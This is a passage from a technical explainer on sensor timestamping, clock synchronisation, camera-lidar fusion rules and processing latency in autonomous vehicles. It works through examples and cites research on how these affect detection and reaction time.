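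Real arrival timestamps can be much worse. *The Syncline Model* (Jellum, Bryne and colleagues, 2022) compares ways to timestamp sensor data on mobile robots. A dedicated circuit can timestamp a measurement to within nanoseconds, while software that timestamps it on arrival under an ordinary operating system can be off by hundreds of milliseconds. One common type of USB adapter alone can delay data by up to 16 ms. In an intermediate option, the sensor sends an electrical pulse at the moment of capture and the computer's processor records when the pulse arrives, but it may do so late if it is busy.

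Network traffic also affects arrival timestamps. In *Time Synchronization in modular collaborative robots*, San Vicente Gutiérrez, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2018) loaded a robot arm's network to 90% of its capacity, which severely disrupted the arm's messages. Giving the robot's own data priority almost eliminated the delays. *Time Sync, PTP, Timestamping, and Latency Models*, a set of engineering notes on a personal website, suggests checking for this problem by comparing the capture timestamp with the time of receipt and seeing whether errors grow with processor or network load.

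Software can also discard a good timestamp. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes a production driving computer from Sony Honda Mobility. In an early version, the program that merged the sensor data stamped its output with the time of the merge, and every later program used that time. The redesigned version stamps the data with the midpoint of the front camera's exposure and keeps that timestamp through to the planned trajectory.

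### How accurate the timing has to be

The Syncline model of Jellum and colleagues compares the error from timing with the sensor's own error, much as Kopetz and Puschner do for delay. It calculates the worst-case position error due to timing as

position error = (v + d × ω) × timing error

where v is the vehicle's top speed, d is the distance to the object and ω (omega) is the fastest rate of turn in radians per second. The critical timing error is the one that makes this equal to the sensor's own error:

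critical timing error = sensor error ÷ (v + d × ω)

If a sensor has 5 cm of noise and the relative speed is 30 m/s with no turning, the critical timing error is 0.05 ÷ 30 seconds, or about 1.7 ms.

| Timing error | Position error from timing | Worst-case total with 5 cm of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 0.3 cm | 5.3 cm |
| 1.7 ms | 5 cm | 10 cm |
| 10 ms | 30 cm | 35 cm |
| 50 ms | 1.5 m | 1.55 m |

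Above 1.7 ms, a better sensor brings little benefit until engineers improve the timing. Well below it, better clocks bring little benefit.

The critical timing error is smaller when the vehicle turns. For a car, Jellum and colleagues assume a top speed of 30 m/s, a turn of 17.3 degrees per second and objects 50 m away. The turn adds the equivalent of 15 m/s, which lowers the critical timing error from 1.7 to 1.1 ms. Their model includes only the vehicle's own movement. On a straight road, an oncoming car at 30 m/s would double the relative speed and halve the critical timing error to about 0.8 ms.

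The model adds the two errors as if they always pointed in the same direction. If they are independent, the typical total at the critical point is about 7 cm instead of 10 cm. Jellum and colleagues compared the model with simulations and left tests on real measurements for later work. The model still gives a useful order of magnitude for fast traffic, where timestamps should be accurate to about a millisecond.

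### Keeping the clocks together

Each sensor and computer has its own clock, usually based on a quartz crystal. If two clocks drift apart by 50 microseconds every second, a plausible rate for cheap crystals, the gap between them reaches the 1.7 ms limit in about half a minute. The car therefore has to keep correcting them.

The Precision Time Protocol (PTP, or IEEE 1588) synchronizes clocks over the car's data network. One device is the leader, and the others adjust their clocks to match its clock. In the basic exchange, the leader sends a message at time t1 on its own clock, and the follower receives it at t2 on the follower's clock. The follower replies at t3, and the leader receives the reply at t4. The leader reports t1 and t4 to the follower, which then has all four times.

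The first difference, t2 − t1, contains the travel time plus the amount by which the follower's clock is ahead. The second, t4 − t3, contains the travel time minus that amount. Adding and subtracting them separates the two unknowns, which gives the formulas in a network equipment manual on ManualsLib:

travel time = [(t2 − t1) + (t4 − t3)] ÷ 2

clock offset = [(t2 − t1) − (t4 − t3)] ÷ 2

Suppose the follower's clock is 500 microseconds ahead of the leader's and each message takes 2 microseconds to arrive. If the leader sends a message at 0, the follower receives it at 502 on its own clock. The follower replies at 600, which is 100 on the leader's clock, and the leader receives the reply at 102. Receive time minus send time is 502 for the first message and −498 for the reply. From these, the follower calculates a travel time of 2 microseconds and an offset of 500, and sets its clock back by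 500 microseconds.

The calculation assumes that a message takes equally long in both directions, as chip maker Microchip notes in *Introduction to IEEE 802.1AS / IEEE 1588*. If it doesn't, the clock is wrong by half the difference. For example, if a message takes 2 microseconds one way and 4 the other, the clock is off by 1 microsecond, and repeating the exchange won't reveal the error. *Over-the-Air Time Synchronization for URLLC* (2018) lists such asymmetric links and inaccurate timestamps as the errors that remain after synchronisation.

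Large asymmetries mostly arise when messages wait in a queue inside a network switch. Generalised PTP (gPTP, or IEEE 802.1AS), the version that carmakers use, avoids this by measuring each cable separately. Neighbouring devices exchange a request and a response, then calculate the travel time from four timestamps. Texas Instruments (2025) describes this method for its automotive network chips, and Eclipse S-CORE describes it for open-source car software. Every switch has to take part, according to Meinberg's *Five-minute facts about packet timing* (2024), so gPTP would not work across a switch that doesn't support it.

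Each switch also has to make its timestamps in hardware, which *The TSN Building Blocks in Linux* (2022) reports can be orders of magnitude more accurate than making them in software. By default, gPTP synchronises the clocks eight times a second, according to *Towards Time Sensitive Networking on Smart Cities* (2023). A clock that drifts by 50 microseconds per second would gain or lose only about 6 microseconds between corrections, even if its rate were never adjusted.

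IEEE, the body behind the standard, says in *Time-Sensitive Networking for Automotive In-Vehicle Communications* that such protocols can be accurate to less than a microsecond. San Vicente Gutiérrez and colleagues measured that level of accuracy with PTP on their robot arm over ten minutes. A car moving at 30 m/s travels 0.03 mm in one microsecond. Well-synchronised clocks are therefore over a thousand times more accurate than the Syncline limit requires, and the larger errors are likely to come from timestamps that mark the wrong moment.

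Carmakers can still set up clock synchronisation in several ways. In June 2025, IEEE published an automotive profile that narrows the general network standards for use in cars, according to IEEE 802.1's *P802.1DG*. The profile allows more than one method of synchronisation, according to a May 2026 draft proposal at IEEE 802 to specify which features devices should support.

### When every sensor shares the same wrong clock

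Cars carry overlapping sensors so that one can cover for another's failure. This overlap does not protect against a bad leader clock, because every sensor that follows the clock gets the same wrong time. Three cameras with the same timing error agree with one another, so a majority vote would accept the wrong time.

The harm from a clock fault depends on its type. If the leader clock runs slightly fast and the other clocks on board follow it, the intervals between frames stay almost correct. A clock that gains 50 microseconds every second distorts calculated speeds by only 0.005%. The car may still misjudge its position if its satellite receiver keeps the correct time, because the receiver's timestamps will no longer match those on the other data.

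A sudden jump in the leader clock is worse. If the clock jumps back by 100 ms, new images get timestamps that the software has already seen on older data. The software may then pair a new image with an old lidar scan, or calculate a speed from an interval that is far too short or negative. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined a faulty leader clock of this kind. The camera and lidar timestamps shifted with the clock, and the fusion software produced mismatched or outdated pairs, which worsened object detection.

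To catch such a fault, the car needs a source of time that does not depend on the leader. A computer can keep a second clock that never adjusts to the network and compare how much time has passed on each. Even a cheap crystal would be enough to reveal a jump of 100 ms immediately. It would be less useful for detecting a slow drift, which could look like the crystal's own drift.

### Triggering the camera and the lidar together

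Accurate clocks let engineers measure the time between two captures, but don't shorten it. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second and isn't timed to the lidar, a lidar point may be captured up to 17 ms before or after the nearest picture. An oncoming car with a relative speed of 60 m/s comes 1 m closer in that time. Engineers can reduce the gap by triggering the camera when the lidar beam passes through the camera's view.

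Fan and colleagues lock the rotation of Zoox's lidars to the clock, so each beam points in the same direction at the same point in every cycle. A camera starts its first row when the beam reaches the end of that camera's field of view. The beam takes 25 ms to cross a 90-degree view, so the lidar points it captured first are 25 ms older than the start of the picture. Saito and colleagues instead align the middle of the camera's exposure with the middle of the lidar's scan. With the same 90-degree view and a very short exposure, centring the picture on the beam's crossing would halve the largest gap to 12.5 ms.

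The Sony Honda computer depends on this lock because each program must finish within a 100 ms cycle that starts from the camera's exposure. Saito and colleagues explain that if the sensors drift, the programs lose spare time until one misses its cycle. They illustrate this with one recording and don't report how often it happens.

Finding the right trigger time takes testing. *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) tried a range of delays between roadside sensors and checked how well the lidar points for three road users fell inside their outlines in the camera images. The best delays relative to the lidar were 30, 50 and 65 ms for the left, middle and right cameras. They probably differ because the lidar beams reach each camera's view at a different time. Using one delay for all three would leave an error of at least 17.5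 ms in at least one camera.

### What timing errors do to detection

Fan and colleagues measured how old camera data affects a detection network that combines cameras, lidar and radar. They trained it on well-aligned data, then tested it with camera images that were always 100 ms late. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects the network finds.

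| Test condition | Cars | Cyclists and motorcyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors aligned | 52.8% | 32.1% | 28.2% |
| Camera 100 ms late | 36.6% | 14.1% | 6.3% |
| No camera data | 52.9% | 30.9% | 30.1% |
| Camera 100 ms late, after training with some misaligned data | 52.1% | 32.1% | 26.8% |

The late images did far more harm than having no images. Performance on pedestrians fell most, probably because a small shift is enough to separate a narrow object in the image from its lidar points. The timestamps in this test were correct, and the network received the time offset of every lidar and radar point. But its training had never required those offsets, so it had not learned to use them. Adding misaligned examples to the training data, about 1.25% as many as the aligned ones, recovered almost all of the lost performance.

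The camera contributed little to this network even when it was on time, so the table may not apply to systems that rely more on cameras. A constant delay of 100 ms is also harsher than normal operation. In a 30-minute recording from a busy scene, Fan and colleagues found that sensors were sometimes one frame late.

Better use of capture times also improves alignment in recorded data. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset for cars that share sensor data, compared three ways of matching lidar objects with camera images. Their average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.37 when the researchers matched frames by timestamps alone. It rose to 0.45 when they accounted for when the lidar scanned each camera's view, and to 0.46 when they used the average capture time of the points on each object. Most of the gain came from the simpler correction. Even the best method left each object's lidar and camera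 centres about 50 pixels apart on average, so timing was probably not the only source of error.

Timing errors can also affect the labels that researchers use to train and test their networks. People usually label objects in lidar data by drawing a 3D box around the points and giving every box in a sweep the same timestamp. If the lidar hit a moving car 30 ms after that time, the box shows where the car was 30 ms later than the timestamp. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in two public datasets and one of their own. They estimated each object's motion, moved its lidar points to where they would have been at the timestamp, and fitted the box again.

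Some of the original boxes were up to 2.5 m out of place. The errors were mainly along the direction of travel and grew with speed, as expected if timing is the cause. They were no smaller for nearby objects, which matter most for safety.

Justo Miro and colleagues then added similarly sized random errors to the test answers in Argoverse 2, a public dataset, and rescored an existing detection network. Its average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, fell from 30.5 to 26.0. This 4.5-point drop is larger than the network's 2.3-point lead over its predecessor. The researchers based the error sizes on only ten sequences, chosen for their fast traffic, so the experiment probably overstates the effect on the whole dataset. Still, small differences between published detection scores deserve some caution for fast-moving objects.

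### Shortening the capture itself

Most lidar software waits for a full turn before it starts detecting objects, although data arrives throughout the turn. *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* (2021) describes how a lidar sends the data from each turn as a stream of packets, each covering one sector of the circle. Detection software can process these sectors as they arrive.

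Suppose the software divides a 100 ms sweep into ten sectors of 36 degrees. If a pedestrian steps into view just after the beam has passed, the beam still takes 100 ms to return. Software that processes full sweeps may then hold the data for another 100 ms until the sweep ends, but with sectors it holds the data for at most 10 ms. This reduces the longest delay before processing starts from 200 to 110 ms.

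A sector may contain only part of an object. A car 4.5 m long that is 5 m to the side spans about 48 degrees, which is too wide for one sector. The software has to store the previous sectors and join the pieces, and it has to process each sector within 10 ms or the data will queue up.

Each pixel in an event camera works independently instead of contributing to a frame. It sends an event as soon as the brightness changes by more than a threshold, with a timestamp accurate to microseconds. A moving edge produces a stream of events, while an unchanging part of the view produces almost none. The camera therefore responds very quickly without sending much data, but its output contains little of the colour and texture that help software recognise objects.

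Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras* (Nature), combined an event camera with an ordinary camera. One network processes the ordinary images, and a second uses events to update the detections between images. With an ordinary camera running at 20 frames a second, the combination matched the latency of a 5,000-frame-a-second camera, reducing the interval without new information from 50 ms to 0.2 ms. It needed only about as much data as a 45-frame-a-second camera.

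Event cameras have limits on the road. When the car moves, almost every edge in its view moves too, so the data volume rises with speed and scene detail. Flickering lamps also produce events, while an object that stays still in the image may produce none. Faster capture also shortens only part of the delay. Saving up to 50 ms at the sensor would still leave the 164 ms that computing took on average in Yu and colleagues' shuttles.

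## How data from several sensors is matched and merged

Accurate timestamps show when each sensor captured its data, but the fusion software still has to select which measurements to combine. Sensors run at different rates, and detection takes longer for some than for others, so measurements of the same moment reach the software at different times. The software can wait for matching data, but the data it already has gets older in the meantime. If it merges the newest data from each sensor without waiting, it combines measurements taken at different moments.

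Time disparity is the spread between the capture times of the data in one fusion step. Li (2022) warns in *Worst Case Time Disparity Analysis of Message Sync* that fusion becomes much less useful, or even meaningless, if the disparity is too large.

### A 30 Hz camera and a 10 Hz lidar

For example, a camera might take 30 pictures a second and a lidar might make 10 sweeps a second. Detection takes 40 ms for a picture and 90 ms for a sweep. The two sensors don't share a trigger, and each sweep's timestamp is 10 ms later than the nearest picture's.

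| Data | Captured at | Reaches fusion at |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 100 ms | 140 ms |
| Picture | 133 ms | 173 ms |
| Lidar sweep | 110 ms | 200 ms |
| Picture | 167 ms | 207 ms |
| Picture | 200 ms | 240 ms |
| Picture | 233 ms | 273 ms |
| Lidar sweep | 210 ms | 300 ms |

If the software waits for the best match, it holds the picture captured at 100 ms until the sweep captured at 110 ms arrives. The two captures are only 10 ms apart, so a car with a relative speed of 30 m/s moves just 30 cm between them. But the picture is 100 ms old by the time the software uses it, and the next result comes 100 ms after that.

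If the software instead merges every picture with the latest sweep, it produces a result every 33 ms from pictures that are only 40 ms old. The pictures that arrive at 207, 240 and 273 ms are all merged with the sweep from 110 ms, so the time gap between picture and sweep grows from 57 to 90 to 123 ms. The same car's positions in the two sets of data are 1.7, 2.7 and 3.7 m apart. At the larger distances, the software could easily mistake it for two cars.

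Suppose a pedestrian first appears in the picture from 133 ms. Software that merges at once includes the pedestrian at 173 ms. Software that waits for the best match skips this picture and the next, because neither is the closest to a sweep. It first includes the pedestrian at 300 ms, using the picture from 200 ms. At 14 m/s, the ego vehicle travels 1.8 m in the extra 127 ms.

Extrapolation makes this tradeoff less severe. The software can move the car's lidar-measured position forward to the time of the camera image. If its speed estimate is off by 0.5 m/s, an interval of 123 ms adds only about 6 cm of error. This works only for objects whose speed the software has already estimated, so it doesn't help with a pedestrian who has just appeared.

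### Matching rules in ROS 2

ROS 2 is widely used robotics middleware (software that carries messages between programs). The open-source driving platform Autoware runs on it. ROS 2's synchronisers keep a queue of messages for each sensor and release a set, with one message from each queue, when the set fits a matching rule. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these rules. The C++ synchroniser accepts up to nine inputs, according to ROS's *Message Filters*.

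ExactTime combines only messages with identical timestamps, so each set waits for its slowest message. In the example it would never output a set, because the camera and lidar timestamps always differ by at least 10 ms. The rule suits sensors that share a trigger and a timestamp, or several results computed from the same image. Even when timestamps match, the data may not all come from the same moment, because the points in a lidar sweep are measured at different times.

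ApproximateTime looks for the set with the smallest disparity. The search starts from a "pivot", a message that the next set must contain (*message filters/ApproximateTime*, ROS documentation). In the example, the sweep from 110 ms becomes the pivot when it arrives. The synchroniser then picks the queued picture from 100 ms because it is closer in time to the sweep than the one from 133 ms.

The search is harder if the picture from 133 ms has not arrived yet, because a closer one, say from 112 ms, might still be on its way. If the synchroniser is set to expect pictures at least 30 ms apart, it can rule this out and release the set immediately. Otherwise it has to wait for the next picture. Casini and colleagues note that wrong information about message timing can significantly degrade the rule's performance.

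Two measures describe the delay that ApproximateTime adds. Passing latency is the time a message spends in the synchroniser, which is 60 ms for the picture taken at 100 ms. Reaction latency also includes the time lost when the synchroniser discards messages, as it did with the first two pictures of the pedestrian.

Sources disagree about whether ApproximateTime limits the disparity. Casini and colleagues say it groups messages within a specified time window. Mehran and Ulus (2024), who used the rule with Autoware in *Runtime Verification Containers for Publish/Subscribe Networks*, say it needs no such window. ROS also lists a separate rule, ApproximateEpsilonTime. Epsilon usually stands for a small tolerance, so the window Casini and colleagues describe may belong to that rule.

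LatestTime releases a set whenever the fastest sensor delivers a message, and repeats the last message from each slower sensor, according to ROS's *Namespace message_filters*. It puts no limit on the time disparity within a set, so if the lidar fails, it can keep pairing new camera images with the last lidar sweep. The fusion program must therefore itself check how old the data is. Casini and colleagues also report a design flaw that can make the latency unbounded in some situations. The researchers who found it proposed a small revision that fixes it.

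SEAM, a research method, lets engineers set the largest disparity they will accept. It takes the earliest message from each queue that keeps the set within this limit, even if a later one would match more closely, and it doesn't need to predict when later messages will arrive. By this description, a limit of 50 ms would pair the sweep from 110 ms with the picture from 67 ms, although the one from 100 ms is closer. A limit of 20 ms would pair the sweep with the closer picture, and a limit of 5 ms would produce no sets.

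| Rule | What it matches | Time disparity | Added waiting | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExactTime | Identical timestamps | Zero between timestamps | Until the slowest message arrives | No output |
| ApproximateTime | The closest set around a pivot | As small as possible, but without a fixed limit | Until no closer set is possible | Picture from 100 ms with sweep from 110 ms |
| LatestTime | The newest message from each sensor | No limit | None for the fastest sensor | A set for every picture, with 57 to 123 ms of disparity |
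| SEAM with a 20 ms limit | The earliest messages within the limit | At most 20 ms | Until a set within the limit exists | Same as ApproximateTime |

A fixed limit is useful because engineers can convert it into a position error. At a relative speed of 30 m/s, a time disparity of 20 ms can separate the camera and lidar positions by at most 60 cm.

### When the fusion program runs

*Modeling and Scheduling of Fusion Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sobhani and Kim, 2025) identifies three ways that Autoware's fusion programs start. Some run on a timer and use the newest data available. Others, such as the program that merges tracked objects, wait until every input has new data. A third group, including a program that predicts whether something is blocking the view of a traffic light, runs as soon as any input changes.

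Sobhani and Kim wrote these behaviours as mathematical constraints and used a solver to search for the best schedule. In one small test, one sensor delivered data every 5 time units and the other every 7, and each task took 1 unit on a single processor core. With immediate fusion, the maximum reaction time was 9 units and the maximum disparity was 6. Waiting for both sensors raised the maximum reaction time to 12 but cut the maximum disparity to 2. The same pattern appeared in a test with faster sensors and two cores, and in a comparison on 100 randomly generated systems.

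Immediate fusion also uses more computing power, because every new input triggers all the later steps. In a model of a navigation system on one core, the solver found a workable schedule for immediate fusion only with one camera. When fusion waited for all inputs, the system could handle ten cameras, and its maximum reaction time rose from 155 ms with one camera to 200 ms with ten. Sobhani and Kim ran these schedules on a Raspberry Pi, a small, low-cost computer, and the measured times were within half a millisecond of the predictions.

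When fusion ran on a timer, reaction times were best if the timer's period was close to the sensors' period. A much faster timer could give worse results than periods picked at random.

The solver assumes each task always takes its worst-case time, and the random systems had at most 14 tasks. A typical Autoware setup can start nearly 100 communicating programs, according to Mehran and Ulus. The trade-off between reaction time and disparity probably holds for larger systems, but the exact figures apply only to these small ones.

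### Measurements that arrive out of order

In the example, the sweep from 110 ms arrives after the picture from 133 ms. If the tracking software has already used that picture, the sweep is older than the software's current estimate. Engineers call this an out-of-sequence measurement. Treating the sweep as current would misplace an object moving at 30 m/s by 0.7 m. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, warns that this mistake distorts the estimate's uncertainty and can make the estimate jump visibly.

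The simplest solution is to discard late data. ROS 2 has a filter that drops any message with an earlier timestamp than the last one it received. This does little harm if late messages are rare. In the example, however, every lidar sweep arrives after a newer picture, so the tracking software would never use the lidar.

A more thorough solution is to roll the filter back and replay the later data. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes software that stores a snapshot of its tracks and the matching measurements after every update. When a late measurement arrives, the software works through these steps:

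1. It searches backwards for the last snapshot older than the late measurement, and collects the newer measurements on the way. In the example, it finds the snapshot from 100 ms and collects the picture from 133 ms.
2. It restores that snapshot, which undoes all later updates.
3. It extrapolates the tracks by 10 ms, to 110 ms, and applies the lidar sweep.
4. It extrapolates them by another 23 ms and applies the picture from 133 ms again.

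The tracks are now the same as if the data had arrived in the right order. This method needs memory for the snapshots and computing time for the replay. The replay takes longer if the measurement is very late or the other sensors are fast. With an inertial sensor that takes 200 readings a second, a delay of 90 ms means replaying 18 readings, and a delay of one second means replaying 200. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* uses a one-second buffer for late satellite positions. A measurement older than the buffer still has to be discarded.

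The replay must also finish before much new data arrives. Garcia Cifuentes, Issac and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Articulated Real-Time Tracking for Robot Manipulation*, combined delayed camera images with readings from a robot arm's joints, which arrived every 1 to 3 ms. For speed, they used a separate small filter for each joint, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of joints rather than with its cube, as it would with one large filter. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) describes a different shortcut that stores combined results for stretches of inertial data. The time to recalculate the uncertainty then no longer depends on the number of inertial readings, but the result is only approximate.

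The car also needs to know its position during a replay. *Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion* (2017) uses two filters for this. The first updates the current position with every inertial reading, while the second goes back to process late measurements and then corrects the first.

A third solution corrects the current estimate without replaying anything. The software works backwards to estimate where the object was when the sensor took the late measurement, a step called retrodiction. If it estimates that a car was 50 m away but the lidar measured 49.6 m, it shifts its estimate of the car's current position by part of the 40 cm difference. The size of the correction depends on the uncertainty of both values and on how closely the past position is linked to the present one.

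This avoids the replay but needs more complicated mathematics, especially with several objects. The method in *Continuous-discrete multiple target tracking with out-of-sequence measurements* (2021) keeps estimates of whole trajectories and allows for objects that were present only between two earlier updates. Rollback seems better for delays of around 100 ms and a simple filter for each object, because it repeats only a few quick calculations.

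### A production computer that merges on exposure time

Replaying is much harder for a neural network that fuses the sensor data itself, because the network would have to reprocess whole frames. Saito and colleagues avoid this problem in the Sony Honda Mobility computer by ensuring that the most important data arrives in sync. Their June 2026 study describes the original design, its replacement and the resulting latency.

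The computer has two general-purpose chips, which each run more than 50 programs, and two more chips for neural networks. It receives data from several cameras, a lidar and five radars. In the original design, a fusion program ran every 100 ms and waited for all the detection programs, so the slowest one limited all the others. If a program missed a cycle, its data had to wait for the next, which made the worst-case latency 100 ms longer than normal.

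Detection also overloaded the first chip's processor, so the engineers had to put the planning software on the second chip. Every result then had to cross a connection between the chips, which added an unpredictable delay.

The new design gives priority to one chain of programs. The chain starts with a network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and continues through tracking and fusion with other results to planning. It runs on the first chip, and less important detection programs run on the second. The fusion program uses the exposure timestamp described earlier as a tag, and starts as soon as the inputs with the same tag have arrived. This removes a wait of up to 100 ms.

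Sign recognition and an additional object detector run on the second chip, and their results can arrive at any time. The fusion program extrapolates these results to the exposure time on the tag, assuming constant velocity. The main chain's data needs no extrapolation at this point because it all refers to that time already.

This makes the data consistent but not current. The planner's output comes 296 ms after the exposure on average, and an object with a relative speed of 30 m/s moves 8.9 m in that time. The software still has to predict where the object will be by then.

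Saito and colleagues recorded more than 400,000 timing events on the computer. Latency from the camera's exposure to the planner's output averaged 54 ms less than the 350 ms budget, a margin of 3.6 times the 15 ms standard deviation. If the latencies were normally distributed, about one cycle in 6,000 would exceed the budget, or one every ten minutes at ten cycles a second. Computing delays often have a longer tail than a normal distribution, so the average and standard deviation alone aren't enough to estimate how often the computer would be late in traffic.

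The same computer runs a second planning path, which produces a trajectory directly from the main network's internal data. Both trajectories come from the same exposure, so the software can compare them fairly. The car normally follows the direct trajectory, but the software switches to the modular one if the direct trajectory leaves the route or breaks traffic rules.

The measurements come from stationary tests and defined scenarios. Saito and colleagues expect more variation in real traffic, where the number of objects and lanes affects processing time, and they give no formal worst-case limit. Their 350 ms budget excludes both sensor capture before the exposure tag and the control of steering and brakes after planning, and they don't explain how they chose it. They also report no latency distribution for the original design, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

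The original design could use timestamps to compensate for sensors that drifted out of sync, but the new design depends on a timing lock between the sensors. In the recording without the lock, some programs ran too long and others stopped before finishing. The car would need a way to detect a lost lock and switch to a slower method that tolerates more timing drift.

### How fusion networks cope with misaligned data

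*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* measured how much late data harms fusion networks. Delaying the lidar by one frame reduced the average precision of 3D object detection by up to 88.5%. In a separate tracking test, delaying the camera by three frames reduced a standard accuracy score by 73%.

In the Zoox experiment described earlier, late camera images did far more harm than missing ones. The networks in the attack study relied mainly on lidar for detection, so late lidar data did the most harm there. Late data seems to do the most harm when it comes from a sensor the network has learned to rely on. Some of the loss probably comes from the scoring, because a network that recognises a car in an old sweep will still draw the box in the wrong place.

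Training can help a great deal, as it did at Zoox. The network's design may also matter. *MambaFusion* (2025), a fusion network that relates features across the whole scene, handled unsynchronised camera and lidar timestamps better than competing networks did. Its developers suggest that relating features this widely helps, perhaps because the network can still connect an object's image to lidar points that no longer line up exactly with it.

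Another approach is to align the camera and lidar data inside the network. A different network also called *MambaFusion* (2026) has a layer that does this. The researchers tested it by shifting the cameras' assumed positions by 10 cm and their assumed angles by 1 degree. These errors lowered the network's score on a 100-point detection benchmark by 5.3 points without the layer and by 3.2 points with it.

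That test involved errors in position, not time. The two are similar when the ego vehicle turns, but a timing error also shifts each moving object by a different amount, depending on its speed and direction, so one correction for the whole image can't fix these shifts.

Matching the data better before it reaches a network also helps. In *CATS-V2V*, accounting for when the lidar hit each object raised the share of objects with a close match between camera and lidar from 12% to 28%.

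### Data from other vehicles

Cars can also share sensor data by radio, so one car can warn another about a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Fusion is hardest here because the cars have separate clocks and the radio delay varies.

*Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (Han, Wang and Liwang, 2026) describes software that first estimates the difference between two cars' clocks by exchanging timestamps, much as PTP does. Radio messages often take longer in one direction than in the other, so the software tracks the difference over many exchanges and estimates its uncertainty. It then adjusts the shared data to the time of fusion.

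The software also selects which parts of the scene to send. It prioritises data that will still be fresh on arrival, has reliable timing and shows something the receiving car's sensors can't detect. Han and colleagues report better detection than with competing methods, but only in simulation.

### Fewer sensor types or more

If fusion adds waiting and disparity, a car with fewer types of sensor, such as a camera-only Tesla, might react faster. Its software doesn't have to wait for a lidar sweep, and late data from one type of sensor can't conflict with on-time data from another. In the earlier example, a camera-only car would detect the pedestrian at 173 ms instead of 300 ms.

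But the delay in that example comes from the matching rule, and a car with a lidar can also use a new picture immediately. Saito and colleagues synchronize their main sensors so the fusion program needn't wait an extra cycle. A camera-only car still has to match its cameras with one another. The Zoox result supports the worry about conflicting sensors, but training largely solved that problem.

Removing a sensor can also delay the car's estimate of an object's speed. Suppose a camera system estimates the distance to another car with an error of up to 0.5 m. A speed calculated from two pictures taken 33 ms apart can then be wrong by 30 m/s, and one calculated from pictures taken one second apart can still be wrong by 1 m/s. Real systems reduce this error by combining many pictures, but collecting them takes time. Radar avoids this delay because it measures speed directly.

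In August 2026, Waymo argued for using all three sensor types, citing what each can detect, the overlap between them and more than 200 million driverless miles. It gave no figures for latency or time disparity. The mileage shows that a car can drive with all three types, but not whether it reacts sooner or later than it would with cameras alone.

To settle the timing question, engineers would have to run the same car with and without lidar and radar and compare how soon it responds to the same events. Saito and colleagues don't report such a comparison either. Their 296 ms is the latency of a system that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and it includes the time for detection, tracking and planning, most of which a camera-only car would also need.

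## How delay builds up in the computer, and how it is measured

A car whose programs need 110 ms of computing time can still take more than 300 ms to react to something on the road. Data spends the rest of that time waiting for a program to start or for a processor to become free.

Liu and colleagues divide reaction time into the sensor wait (the wait for the next frame), module time (when programs are working on that frame), and bubble time (when the frame sits idle between programs).

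Suppose another car cuts in front 10 ms before the camera takes its next picture. When the picture arrives, the detection program needs another 17 ms to finish the previous one. Detection then takes 50 ms and planning 40 ms. The reaction time is 10 + 17 + 50 + 40 = 117 ms, although the programs work on the picture for only 90 ms.

Bubble time depends largely on what makes each program start. Some programs start as soon as new data arrives. Others run on a timer and use whatever data they find, so data that arrives just after the timer fires waits almost a whole period. Programs that start when data arrives usually react sooner, unless data queues up in front of a slow one.

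Objects in the same frame also delay each other's results. Apollo's detection software passes on its results only after it has processed every object in the frame, so the result for a car cutting in directly ahead is delayed while the software processes the parked cars beside it. The front and rear cameras also have equal priority, even when the danger is in front.

### The worst case for a chain of programs

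A processing chain is the sequence of programs through which data passes from a sensor to a command. Take a chain of three programs, each running on its own timer:

| Program | Runs every | Longest response time |
|---|---|---|
| Camera processing | 33 ms | 20 ms |
| Perception | 100 ms | 60 ms |
| Planning | 100 ms | 30 ms |

The response time runs from the moment a program is due to start until it finishes. It includes any wait for a processor, but in this example each program has a processor to itself, so all 110 ms is computing. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* gives a standard bound for such chains, which it credits to Davare and colleagues:

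longest reaction time ≤ sum of all periods + sum of all worst-case response times

Here that is 33 + 100 + 100 + 20 + 60 + 30 = 343 ms. To take this long, the data has to miss the start of every program by an instant:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | A pedestrian steps out just after camera processing has read its input |
| 33 ms | Camera processing runs again and sees the pedestrian |
| 53 ms | It finishes, just after perception has started on older data |
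| 153 ms | Perception runs again |
| 213 ms | It finishes, just after planning has started |
| 313 ms | Planning runs again |
| 343 ms | The command to brake is ready |

In Liu and colleagues' terms, the sensor wait is 33 ms, module time is 110 ms and bubble time is 200 ms. At 14 m/s, the car travels 4.8 m before the command is ready, and computing accounts for only 1.5 m of that.

Small changes can have large effects in such a chain. If perception took 59 ms instead of the 60 ms in the table, it would finish just before planning started, and the command would be ready 100 ms earlier. An engineer who saved that millisecond might mistake the gain for a large improvement in the code. A millisecond lost in the wrong place would add just as much delay.

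The bound covers every possible alignment of the timers, so it is often higher than the longest delay a particular car can have. Engineers can reduce it by fixing the alignment or by starting each later program as soon as its input arrives. With the second change, and with camera processing running every 100 ms, the longest reaction time would be 100 + 110 = 210 ms. Saito and colleagues made a similar change in the Sony Honda computer by starting fusion when matching data arrived.

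### Why reaction time and data age have the same maximum

Günzel, Teper and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Equivalence of Maximum Reaction Time and Maximum Data Age* that a processing chain's maximum reaction time equals its maximum data age.

The earlier camera example, where both quantities were 233 ms, shows why. Frame A's command stays in effect until frame B's command replaces it, and an event just after frame A appears only in frame B. Both quantities therefore cover the same interval, from frame A to frame B's command.

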